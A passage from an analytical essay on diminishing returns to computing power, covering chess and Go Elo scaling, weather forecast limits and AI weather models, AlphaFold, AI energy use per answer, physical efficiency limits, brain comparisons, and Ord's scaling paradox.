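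Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. For three-day weather forecasts the exponent is 0.036, so halving the error takes about 300 million times the computing power. The error falls even more slowly than the loss of language models does under Kaplan's law, but this fit also leaves out a floor below which the error cannot fall, so its exponent is probably too low.

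### Better algorithms and faster machines

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. Those percentages are the R² values in the table, which measure how closely the data follow the fitted line. They do not measure how much of the improvement would have come from running the old programs on faster machines.

If a tenfold increase in speed added only 100 Elo points to a chess program, faster hardware would add 14 points a year at the historical growth rate. If programmers also found better methods worth another 20 points a year on any machine, a regression of Elo on computing power alone would give a gain of 243 points per tenfold increase, with an R² near 100%. That is almost exactly the measured figure, but hardware would have supplied only 41% of the gain.

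Experiments on chess programs show that both hardware and software matter. Thompson and colleagues cite Hippke's finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, whereas IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. Hippke also found that old programs play much better on modern machines. Deep Blue's developers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, so hardware may account for most of the slope at that level of play.

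In Go, a new algorithm made extra hardware more useful. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, spends more effort on moves that have done well in earlier trials. Two years later, the developers of the program MoGo adopted it and moved to supercomputers. A regression that treats the algorithm and the hardware as separate causes can't properly separate their effects, because the algorithm was part of the reason for buying the hardware. In MIT News' *Neil Thompson on computing power and innovation*, Thompson makes a similar point about weather, where users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to exploit faster machines.

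Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power causes better performance, and they support this with evidence from outside their regressions. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, it tests whether running a forecast model for longer improves the results. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines made no difference. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much.

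A stricter test compares changes from one data point to the next, because two quantities that both rise over time can look related when they are not. Here, the chess gain fell to 93 Elo points per tenfold increase and was no longer statistically significant. The Go gain stayed high at 209 points. For weather, only the three-day forecasts showed a significant effect, a fall in error of 0.21 degrees. The test may be too strict, since programmers need time to make use of a new machine, but it leaves the long-run slopes much less certain than they appear from the R² values.

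The oil result is the hardest to interpret. BP's wells became harder to find as companies used up the easy locations, so the researchers adjusted for a decline of 14 percentage points a year before measuring the benefit of computing. Because BP's computing power also grew very steadily, a small error in the estimated decline would produce a large error in the estimated benefit. In the stricter test, that benefit halved to 22 points.

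### What a fixed Elo gain means

Each tenfold increase in computing power has gone with about the same number of Elo points, which looks like a textbook case of diminishing returns. But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. If one player is rated d points above another, the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The odds, meaning the expected score divided by the opponent's, are 10^(d/400). A lead of 242 points gives odds of about 4 to 1, whether the players are beginners or champions. These are the results if a program gains 242 points with every tenfold increase and plays an opponent that never changes:

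| Computing power (multiple of starting amount) | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The expected score flattens, but the odds quadruple in every row. The program with 1,000 units beats the one with 100 by the same margin as the program with 10 beats the one with 1. A player with ten times its rival's computing power therefore has the same advantage however strong both become.

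The odds grow in proportion to computing power raised to the 0.6, so each added unit of computing power still raises them by less than the one before. Doubling the odds takes about 3.1 times as much computing power.

### The value of looking further ahead

Chess programs use much of their computing power to look further ahead. A ply is one turn by one player. If each player has ten moves to consider, looking four plies ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and six plies means a million. Each further ply then takes ten times as much computing and, if the historical trend held, would add 242 Elo points to the program's rating.

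Real chess programs skip or shorten the search of unpromising moves, so an extra ply takes less computation than it would if they searched every move fully. If each extra ply only doubled the computation, the same slope would give about 73 Elo points per ply. As long as each ply multiplies the computation by the same factor, a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of computing power means that every ply adds the same number of points.

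The historical record can't confirm that equality, because later programs also judged positions better. The depth a program reports is also only a rough measure of how far it searches. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish, a leading chess program, searches promising lines beyond its stated depth and others less deeply. The paper adds that with unlimited time, Stockfish would converge on the best line of play. More depth could not improve its moves after that, so the gain per ply must eventually fall to zero. To find where the decline begins, researchers would have to play one program against itself at different depths.

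A single program can stop improving with more training well before it plays perfectly. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned by playing against itself. Its progress levelled off in much the same way at 64 and at 400 searches per move, and further training was expected to add tens of Elo points rather than hundreds. The program was still about 400 points below the upper end of the range for Stockfish 13. At the historical slope, about 45 times the computing power would close that gap, but according to the paper, closing it would probably take changes to the training recipe, such as a larger network or more varied games. The long straight line for chess passes through dozens of different programs, and any one of them may level off much earlier.

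### Weather errors that keep doubling

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which always contains errors. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors grow. If they double every T days, an initial error e0 grows to

error after t days = e0·2^(t/T)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some limit M, which happens after

useful days = T·log2(M/e0)

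Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 8 degrees. An initial error of 1 degree reaches that limit after three doublings, or six days. Each halving of the initial error adds two days, so a forecast that starts with an error of 0.5 degrees is useful for eight days, and one that starts with 0.25 degrees is useful for ten. If each halving requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, the useful range grows with the logarithm of computing power and has no upper limit.

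In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems. Once forecasters have measured the large features well, they can reduce the remaining error only by measuring smaller, faster-changing ones. If the first halving of the error extended the forecast by two days, the next by one day, the next by half a day and so on, no number of halvings would add more than four days.

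The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be usefully forecast is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later work has raised the estimate only slightly. A 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues estimated that a tenfold cut in current errors in forecasts' starting conditions would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

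Doubling the resolution of a weather model also takes about eight times the computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) refined its grid from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by that rule took about 13,000 times as much computation. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that higher resolution brings diminishing returns for large-scale weather, partly because the small features it adds make errors grow faster.

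### A test of the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses that prediction as its next starting point. They compared GraphCast's forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 with the weather that followed, then adjusted the starting conditions step by step to make the forecasts fit better.

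Forecasts from the adjusted starting conditions had 86% less squared error after ten days. In a subset of 61 cases with longer adjustments, the forecasts had practical skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the current weather, so the improved starting conditions were plausible.

However, this method requires data on the future weather, so nobody can use it for a real forecast. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. They reduced the squared error of four-day forecasts by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather had a different grid and could use only part of the adjusted data.

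Vonich and Hakim suggest that large-scale weather may depend only weakly on small-scale errors, which would make the two-week limit too pessimistic. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead argue that tiny errors don't grow rapidly in AI models because of the training data. The data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn a smoother atmosphere than the real one. They tested this explanation on the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified set of equations with both slow and fast variables. Tiny errors did not grow rapidly in AI models trained only on widely spaced data for the slow variables, but they did in models trained on the full data.

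The 2020 forecasts tracked real weather, which would be hard to explain if the model's atmosphere were purely artificial. But their starting conditions were chosen in hindsight, and the forecasts' weak transfer to Pangu-Weather makes them poor evidence for how far better measurements or more compute could extend ordinary forecasts.

### The compute needed for AI weather forecasts

AI weather models have reduced the computation a forecast needs much more than they have extended its range. They match or beat the best physics-based models on many common measures with orders of magnitude less computation. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, note that a single graphics processor is often enough to run one. But these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by combining observations with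 a physics-based model. Their efficiency therefore depends on earlier computation that isn't counted in the computation for each forecast.

AI models also differ from older ones in that finer detail doesn't always improve their forecasts. Pangu-Weather has separate networks that forecast in steps of 24 hours and 1 hour. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously, the 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0. They attribute the difference to fast processes in the hourly data, which make errors grow more quickly. The 1-hour network also takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error, which may explain some of the difference.

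Two studies from 2026 measured how AI weather models improve with training. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five model designs to predict the weather six hours ahead. The loss, an average of squared errors, fell as a power law in the amount of data processed, with exponents from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Microsoft's Aurora, all higher than Chinchilla's 0.28 for text. At a fixed model size, training compute grows in proportion to the data processed, so the same exponents apply to compute. With ten times the data, Aurora's squared error fell 3.2-fold, so its typical error fell about 1.8-fold.

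Subramanian and colleagues covered a wider range of training compute with one simple transformer design. The loss followed a power law from 6×10^16 to 6×10^19 FLOP. At the top of that range, their model matched GraphCast, which they estimate took about 10^21 FLOP to train. They then used the fitted law to plan two larger runs, and both fell short of the predicted improvement:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the largest fitted budget | Parameters | Passes over the data | Result |
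|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3×10^20 | 5 | 385 million | about 6 | Worse than predicted |
| 2.25×10^21 | 37.5 | 1.24 billion | about 14 | Worse than predicted |

The most likely cause was overfitting, since the models had seen the same 38 years of weather many times. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between training and test error, but the loss still didn't reach the predicted level. The shortfall therefore resembles the data shortage in language models and doesn't mark the limit set by chaos. The difference is that developers can't collect decades of additional global weather records.

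Simulated weather may partly substitute for real weather data. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an existing AI model to generate over 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trained a second model on it to make long-range forecasts in one step. The second model's forecasts improved with more artificial data, and after adaptation to real conditions it did about as well as ECMWF's system for forecasts weeks to months ahead. This method turns extra compute into extra training data, though the second model may also learn the first one's mistakes.

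In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue that AI weather models deteriorate beyond two weeks largely because developers train them to predict fine details that are no longer predictable at that range. Their model, which predicts only slowly changing features, performed about as well as ECMWF's physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. This is consistent with a two-week limit on forecasting a particular day's weather, because broad patterns can remain predictable for longer.

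### AlphaFold and the limits of extrapolation

Protein folding is the clearest example of how a new method can change the returns to computing power. Before AlphaFold, one approach was to generate many candidate shapes for a protein and select the best. Rosetta@home did this with tens of thousands of volunteers' computers. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold's deep neural networks on proteins whose shapes were already known.

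Thompson and colleagues measured the gain from extra computing power separately for Rosetta@home. On the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to serve as a template, each tenfold increase in computing power added only 0.3 points out of 100. The gains on two easier groups of proteins were 0.6 and 0.8 points. (The paper's text gives these gains as 3% to 8%, about ten times what its table shows.) Across the five systems in the main comparison, which include AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, the gain on the hardest proteins was 6.7 points per tenfold increase.

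| Basis of the estimate | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain over a 100,000-fold increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rosetta@home, same method throughout | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Five systems, including AlphaFold | 6.7 points | 33 points |

Rosetta's curve was accurate for Rosetta, with an R² of 77% on the hardest proteins, but it was a poor forecast for the field. Extrapolating it implied that more computing power would improve predictions very little, which was true only if researchers kept using that power to generate more candidates.

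In the MIT News interview, Thompson says that increases in computing power predict AlphaFold's breakthroughs well. But the line was fitted to five points that include the AlphaFold results, so it didn't predict them in advance. With so few points, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 2 to 11 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Thompson and colleagues also estimated AlphaFold 1's computing power, putting it at four times that of a similar program. The comparison supports the narrower claim that deep learning made it possible to turn much more computing power into accuracy.

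Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an older estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records. The estimate assumed a method that searches the records for a day resembling today. Neural networks now make good forecasts after training on about 40 years of data, because they learn how weather changes instead of looking for a close match.

A curve fitted to one method's results can greatly underestimate what more compute will achieve once researchers find a better method. A curve fitted across many methods can overestimate it, because the trend will continue only if researchers keep finding new methods at the same rate.

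## Energy measurements, intelligence per watt and physical limits

Chess programs and weather models gained so much computing power partly because engineers kept getting more operations out of each unit of electricity. Measurements of how accuracy changes with energy use reflect both that efficiency and how much each extra operation improves the result.

### From operations to joules

The energy needed for a computation is

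energy = C·P / (u·F)

Here C is the number of operations, P the power the chip draws, F its peak speed in operations per second, and u its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4×10^12 operations per joule. At 40% utilisation, a training run of GPT-4's size (2×10^25 operations) would take 3.5×10^13 joules, or about 9.7 gigawatt-hours. Cooling and the rest of the data centre would add to that.

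Utilisation is usually much lower when a chip serves one user. For every token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. If it handles a batch of queries together, each reading serves all of them. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Nvidia's B200 chip:

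| Queries handled at once | Power | Energy per answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 255 W | 6,449 J |
| 64 | 883 W | 548 J |

Generating 64 answers in a batch drew 3.5 times the power of generating them one at a time, but used a twelfth of the energy per answer. These figures imply that the batch took about 40 seconds, whereas the same answers would have taken 27 minutes one at a time. Low power draw is therefore weak evidence of low energy use per answer.

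Published figures vary widely for the same reason. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that estimates that ignore batching and similar standard techniques are 4 to 20 times too high. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) criticizes Hugging Face's AI Energy Score for this, since it handles one query at a time. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning the system can sometimes save more than 40% of the energy without changing what the model computes. Many studies also count only the graphics processor, which accounted for 58.8% of the whole system's energy in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026).

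### A million queries on local models

Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied whether small models on people's own machines could take over work from data centres. They tested more than 20 "local" models, which use at most 20 billion parameters for each token, on eight types of AI chip, from Apple's M4 Max to the B200. Each query was a single message. About 500,000 queries came from real ChatGPT conversations, 500,000 from a collection of reasoning questions, and 38,500 from the academic tests MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Intelligence per watt (IPW) is the average accuracy on these queries divided by the average power.

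For questions with a known answer, the researchers compared the model's response with that answer. For chat, they used Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, to compare the response with its own, and counted a win or a tie as correct. Qwen3-235B may have been biased towards its own responses.

At least one local model succeeded on 88.7% of the queries. A system would match this figure only if it always picked the right model, as with coverage in repeated sampling. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.4%. Taking the best of 20 answers also counts lucky ones as successes. On questions with ten options, like those in MMLU-Pro, at least one of 20 independent random guesses would be right 88% of the time. Most of the million queries had no options to guess from, so guessing can't explain the overall result. But picking the best answer does help explain why the local models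 together beat three frontier models together on three of the four sets, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge.

The study also compared the best local model and chip of each year. The power figures below follow from dividing accuracy by IPW:

| Year | Model and hardware | Accuracy | Power | Percentage points per watt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W | 0.079 |
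| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W | 0.180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W | 0.418 |

Intelligence per watt (IPW) rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware, and a revised version of the paper keeps these figures. The factors come from the table, where accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell 1.7-fold.

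The gain from accuracy can't continue for long, because accuracy on the same queries can rise only another 1.4-fold, from 71.3% to 100%. After that, IPW on these queries could improve only through lower power, even if models learned to solve far harder problems.

The hardware factor is also uncertain. The same M4 Max draws about 353 watts when it runs the Qwen3 models, according to the accuracy and IPW figures in another of the paper's tables. At that power, the change of hardware since 2023 would have lowered IPW. GPT-OSS-120B may draw less because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. If so, the model accounts for some of the 1.7 hardware factor.

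### Average and marginal returns

Suppose one system answers 70% of questions correctly at 30 watts, and another answers 90% at 300 watts. The first gets 2.3 percentage points per watt and the second 0.3, so the first looks almost eight times better by this measure. Ten copies of the first would draw the same 300 watts as the second, but if all ten fail on the same hard questions, together they still answer only 70% correctly.

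IPW is an average return. Diminishing returns concern the marginal return, which here is 20 points for 270 extra watts, or 0.074 points per watt. Whether those watts are worth having depends on the value of the hard answers, which the ratio leaves out. If A is accuracy and P is power, the ratio changes with power as

d(A/P)/dP = (A′ − A/P) / P

where A′ is the marginal return. The ratio falls whenever the next watt adds less than the average watt so far, and accuracy may still be rising at that point. It can also reward doing almost nothing. A program that guesses on a four-option test scores 25%, and at a tenth of a watt it would get 250 points per watt.

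Accuracy per watt also ignores how long each answer takes, which accuracy per joule includes. If the 30-watt system takes 20 seconds per answer and the 300-watt system takes two, both use 600 joules per answer, so the more accurate one scores higher. Accuracy per joule is also the better measure for a data centre with a fixed power supply, because the number of correct answers it can produce per second equals its power times its accuracy per joule. Power matters more for a phone or laptop, which would overheat if it drew too much.

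Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that rankings are the same whichever measure one uses, but some of their own results contradict this. On the B200, with one query at a time, two Qwen3 models compare as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Power | Energy per answer | Points per watt | Points per kilojoule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 253 W | 6.6 kJ | 0.227 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 253 W | 11.8 kJ | 0.275 | 5.9 |

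The larger model has higher accuracy per watt, and the smaller one has higher accuracy per joule. Both draw the same power, so ranking them by IPW is the same as ranking them by accuracy. The larger model uses 5.2 more kilojoules per answer to score 12 points higher, a marginal return of 2.3 points per kilojoule, which is about a quarter of the smaller model's average.

Hardware rankings can reverse too. When the researchers ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 on tasks in a computer terminal, the M4 Max got 3.7 times as much accuracy per watt as a server with eight H100s. The server got three times as much accuracy per joule, because it finished in two seconds instead of 22. A phone running Qwen3-4B drew 9.5 watts against the M4 Max's 240, but took ten times as long. Its accuracy per watt was about 22 times higher and its accuracy per joule only twice as high. (The paper puts the first advantage at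 sevenfold, which doesn't match the accuracy and power it lists.)

The measured rate of progress also depends on the metric. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 5.9 from better hardware. Hardware appears to contribute less than models when accuracy is measured per watt, but more when it is measured per joule, because energy per answer also reflects how much faster newer chips respond.

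Varying a model's numerical precision is another way to measure the marginal return on energy. Storing Qwen3-14B's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered its SuperGPQA score from 54.5% to 49.0% and cut its energy use by a factor of 3.2. The last 5.5 percentage points therefore took over two thirds of the energy used at 16 bits.

A system doesn't have to use this much energy on every question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million queries, in which a program sent easy ones to small local models and hard ones to Qwen3-235B. When the program chose correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy than if it had sent every query to the large model. The savings came from using smaller models, since the local chips were less efficient than the data-centre ones.

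### The energy cost of reasoning

Long reasoning raises energy use mainly by producing more tokens. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, a model used almost exactly the same energy per token, about 30 joules for the whole system, with its reasoning mode on or off:

| Test | Reasoning mode | Tokens per problem | Energy per problem |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | off | 5,991 | 178 kJ |
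| AIME | on | 10,506 | 313 kJ |
| MATH-500 (easier problems) | off | 1,488 | 44 kJ |
| MATH-500 | on | 1,800 | 54 kJ |

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* likewise estimates that energy use grows roughly in proportion to output length. A typical reasoning answer in the paper has 5,000 tokens and a typical ordinary answer has 300, so the reasoning answer takes about 17 times as much energy.

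Energy may grow faster than that for very long answers. A transformer stores some data about every earlier token and reads all of it again to produce the next one. If producing a token costs a fixed amount a plus an amount b for each token already there, an answer of n tokens to a prompt of m tokens costs about

a·n + b·(m·n + n²/2)

The squared term is small at first but eventually dominates. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) builds a formula on this principle and fits it to measurements of 13 models on H100 chips, with an average error of about 12%. Energy per token was constant in the AIME experiment, which suggests that the fixed part of each token's energy use still dominated at 10,000 tokens on that system.

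According to their formula, accuracy per joule is highest at an intermediate amount of reasoning and falls by up to a factor of 3.1 towards the ends of a fourfold range. Very short reasoning gives low accuracy, and the model still uses energy to read the prompt. Beyond the peak, accuracy keeps rising, but energy rises proportionally faster. The marginal return equals the average at the peak, and a user with an important problem has good reason to go past it. The energy figures are calculated from the formula, so the peak might be elsewhere if energy were measured directly.

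Agents use more energy because their prompts are very long. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that a typical agent request takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. Reusing stored data from earlier prompts reduces this to 4.8 times.

The extra cost of reasoning seems to depend on the size of the model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones of similar size:

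| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Ratio of energy use |
|---|---|---:|
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma2 2B | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | Gemma3 27B | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) | Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) | 1.7 |

*MÖVE* attributes the decline to larger reasoning models spending a smaller share of their output on reasoning. The trend is only suggestive because it is based on three pairs of models from different companies. If it holds, using a small model for reasoning saves less energy than its size implies.

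Using more energy doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), DeepSeek's reasoning models used far more energy than other language models and classified texts less accurately. A simple linear model based on word counts beat several of the language models, and energy use for the same task ranged over six orders of magnitude. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which measured the energy used on each benchmark's own requests, also found that models with similar scores can need very different amounts of energy. These comparisons show how much energy a poor choice of model wastes. Measuring the returns to energy requires comparing the best accuracy available at each level of energy use.

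### Scaling and repeated efficiency doublings

If loss falls as a small power of compute, each further improvement takes many times more operations. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that developers can keep supplying those operations only if efficiency keeps doubling.

Lu treats the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the number of operations a standard version of the model would need, and divides it by the efficiency of the whole system to get energy. That efficiency is roughly the product of four factors, one each for the silicon, the precision of the numbers, the model's architecture, and the surrounding software and network. Low-precision arithmetic, for example, leaves the scaling law unchanged but reduces the energy needed to move along the curve.

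Now suppose power stays constant and efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, total compute has grown from its starting amount C0, one year's worth, to

C(t) = C0·(1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β·ln 2))

At the original Chinchilla exponent, halving the reducible loss takes 90 times the compute.

| Doublings of efficiency per year | Time to halve the loss, adding up compute over the years | Time to halve the loss, separate one-year runs |
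|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 89 years | never |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 13 years |
| 0.75 | 7.4 years | 8.7 years |

Lu's formula corresponds to the middle column, which treats the whole period as one training run. Developers normally start new runs on new hardware, so the last column is more realistic. It also strengthens the case for efficiency, because with constant power and no efficiency gains, separate runs of the same length all use the same amount of compute.

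But power has not been constant. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency doubles every two years, it contributes a factor of 1.4 a year, and the remaining factor of 3.5 has to come from more chips, more power or longer runs. This has worked so far and can continue for a while, but power growing at that rate would turn a 100-megawatt data centre into one of about 55 gigawatts in five years. Scaling over decades therefore requires efficiency to keep doubling, and the faster it doubles, the later electricity supply becomes the main constraint.

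It is less clear how fast the relevant efficiency has been doubling. Lu cites a 16-month doubling in the efficiency of training image classifiers, but that figure measures savings in operations, not joules. In Lu's own terms, such savings reduce the compute a task requires without changing efficiency. Lu's other example is a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance over two years, or about four doublings a year. But prices also reflect profit margins and the switch to smaller models, as they do for other fixed levels of performance.

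### The Landauer limit and the room left in silicon

Physics sets a minimum energy for some operations. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the computer's entropy falls by k·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The entropy has to go somewhere, so the machine must release heat of at least

k·T·ln 2

at absolute temperature T. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this result in 1961. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 1.38×10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9×10^−21 joules per bit.

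An H100 at peak speed uses about 7×10^−13 joules per 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the physical minimum for erasing one bit. The actual gap is smaller because a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, for example, the gap is a factor of 250,000, and the physical minimum for a training run of GPT-4's size is about 16 kilowatt-hours, compared with the 9.7 gigawatt-hours calculated above.

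Cooling a chip doesn't bring its total energy use below the room-temperature Landauer limit. At the limit, a chip at 3 kelvin would release a hundredth as much heat per erased bit as one at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the other 99 hundredths to pump that heat up to room temperature. Reversible computing could in principle go below the limit by never erasing information, but it requires circuits that keep or undo their intermediate results, and no commercial AI chip works this way.

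*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) includes the Landauer limit in a general measure of efficiency, along with factors for overhead and for how much information a system erases. But current hardware will run into other obstacles long before it reaches the Landauer limit. Transistors need enough energy to keep their signals distinguishable from thermal noise, the chip has to keep recharging its wires, and transistors leak some current even when they are off.

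*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum energy efficiency of processors built with CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit. Its central estimate is about 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. The estimate depends on several uncertain quantities, above all the energy lost in wires, so the true limit could be much higher or lower.

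A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings, or about 15 years at one doubling every two years. The improvement in a model depends on how it is measured. With the Chinchilla exponent, 200 times the compute for the same energy would cut the reducible loss by 56%. The length of task a model can complete would grow about 59-fold if it scales as the 0.77 power of effective compute, one of the exponents implied by recent progress. Nobody knows whether that exponent would hold over such a range.

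The estimate for silicon already assumes 4-bit numbers, so lower precision could add little. Better architectures and training methods could add more because they reduce the number of operations a task needs. Developers can also keep building power plants, so a limit on operations per joule does not limit total compute. Using that limit to cap attainable IQ also requires an assumption about how intelligence depends on computation.

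### The comparison with the human brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a tenth of what the B200 drew when answering one query at a time. Comparing their efficiency also requires knowing how much computing the brain does, and estimates of that differ enormously.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviews estimates of the brain's equivalent computing speed. One method counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on about 0.1 to 1 signal per second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second in total. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain's equivalent speed is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations per second was more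 likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

| Brain's equivalent speed (operations per second) | Operations per joule at 20 W | Multiple of an H100's peak efficiency |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^13 | 5×10^11 | 0.35 |
| 10^15 | 5×10^13 | 35 |
| 10^17 | 5×10^15 | 3,500 |

If the lowest estimates of the brain's computation are right, current chips already perform more operations per joule than the brain, but if the highest are right, matching the brain would take about as many operations per joule as the central estimate for the best possible silicon. The familiar claim that the brain is vastly more efficient than computers may therefore be true per operation, or only because the brain accomplishes more with each operation.

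Energy per problem is easier to compare than energy per operation. Contestants have three hours for the 15 problems on AIME, so a brain running at about 20 watts uses about 14 kilojoules per problem. The model measured above used 313 kilojoules with reasoning on, about 22 times as much. But the brain needs a body to work, and the whole body uses about 100 watts, or 72 kilojoules per problem. Handling many problems at once might cut the model's figure by a factor of ten or more, so the model and a person may already use similar amounts of energy on this kind of task.

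The energy gap between brains and models is wider for learning. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, while a training run of GPT-4's size would take nearly 3,000 times as much on H100s. This comparison omits the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. It also omits that developers can copy a trained model any number of times, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

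The human brain proves that a physical system can reach human-level intelligence on 20 watts. So if AI systems need megawatts to match people, the cause is their hardware or methods rather than a law of physics. Engineers still may not be able to build anything as efficient, since a brain's circuits differ from silicon in almost every respect. The brain is also only one data point, so it doesn't show how much more intelligent a system would become with 40 watts, or 40 megawatts, used equally well.

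## Arguments that returns flatten before superintelligence

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so anyone who argues about whether AI will reach it has to extend curves beyond the data. Some critics of scaling think the curves become too flat for AI to reach it. Other people expect AI systems to make up for the flattening by improving the methods used to build their successors.

### Ord's scaling paradox

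Toby Ord wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, the Forethought essay behind the 20th-power calculation earlier. The paradox is that scaling laws are remarkably regular and yet describe very poor returns. A pessimist can build the following case on it:

1. Each halving of a language model's loss takes about a million times as much compute.
2. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given quality about threefold a year, but they don't change how steeply the cost rises with quality.
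3. Developers can't multiply their resources by such factors many more times.
4. Therefore scaling will become unaffordable before it produces superintelligence.

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already achieved one such halving and that the next would take a million times more compute. He thought another after that would probably be out of reach. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on the forum LessWrong, interprets the essay as predicting that progress will stall fairly soon unless the next models speed up AI research or someone finds a new way to scale. Ord's own conclusion is milder, that quality scales poorly with resources but its effects on the world may scale much better.

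The first premise uses Kaplan's law, which sets no floor on the loss. Under the original Chinchilla law, halving the reducible loss takes 90 times the compute. A floor would also produce the bend in Chinchilla's curve that Ord takes as a sign of even worse scaling. The second premise fits most of the evidence on methods. But Ord notes that people learn from far less text than language models do, so much more efficient methods must be possible. A developer who found one could run it immediately in the data centres already built for today's methods.

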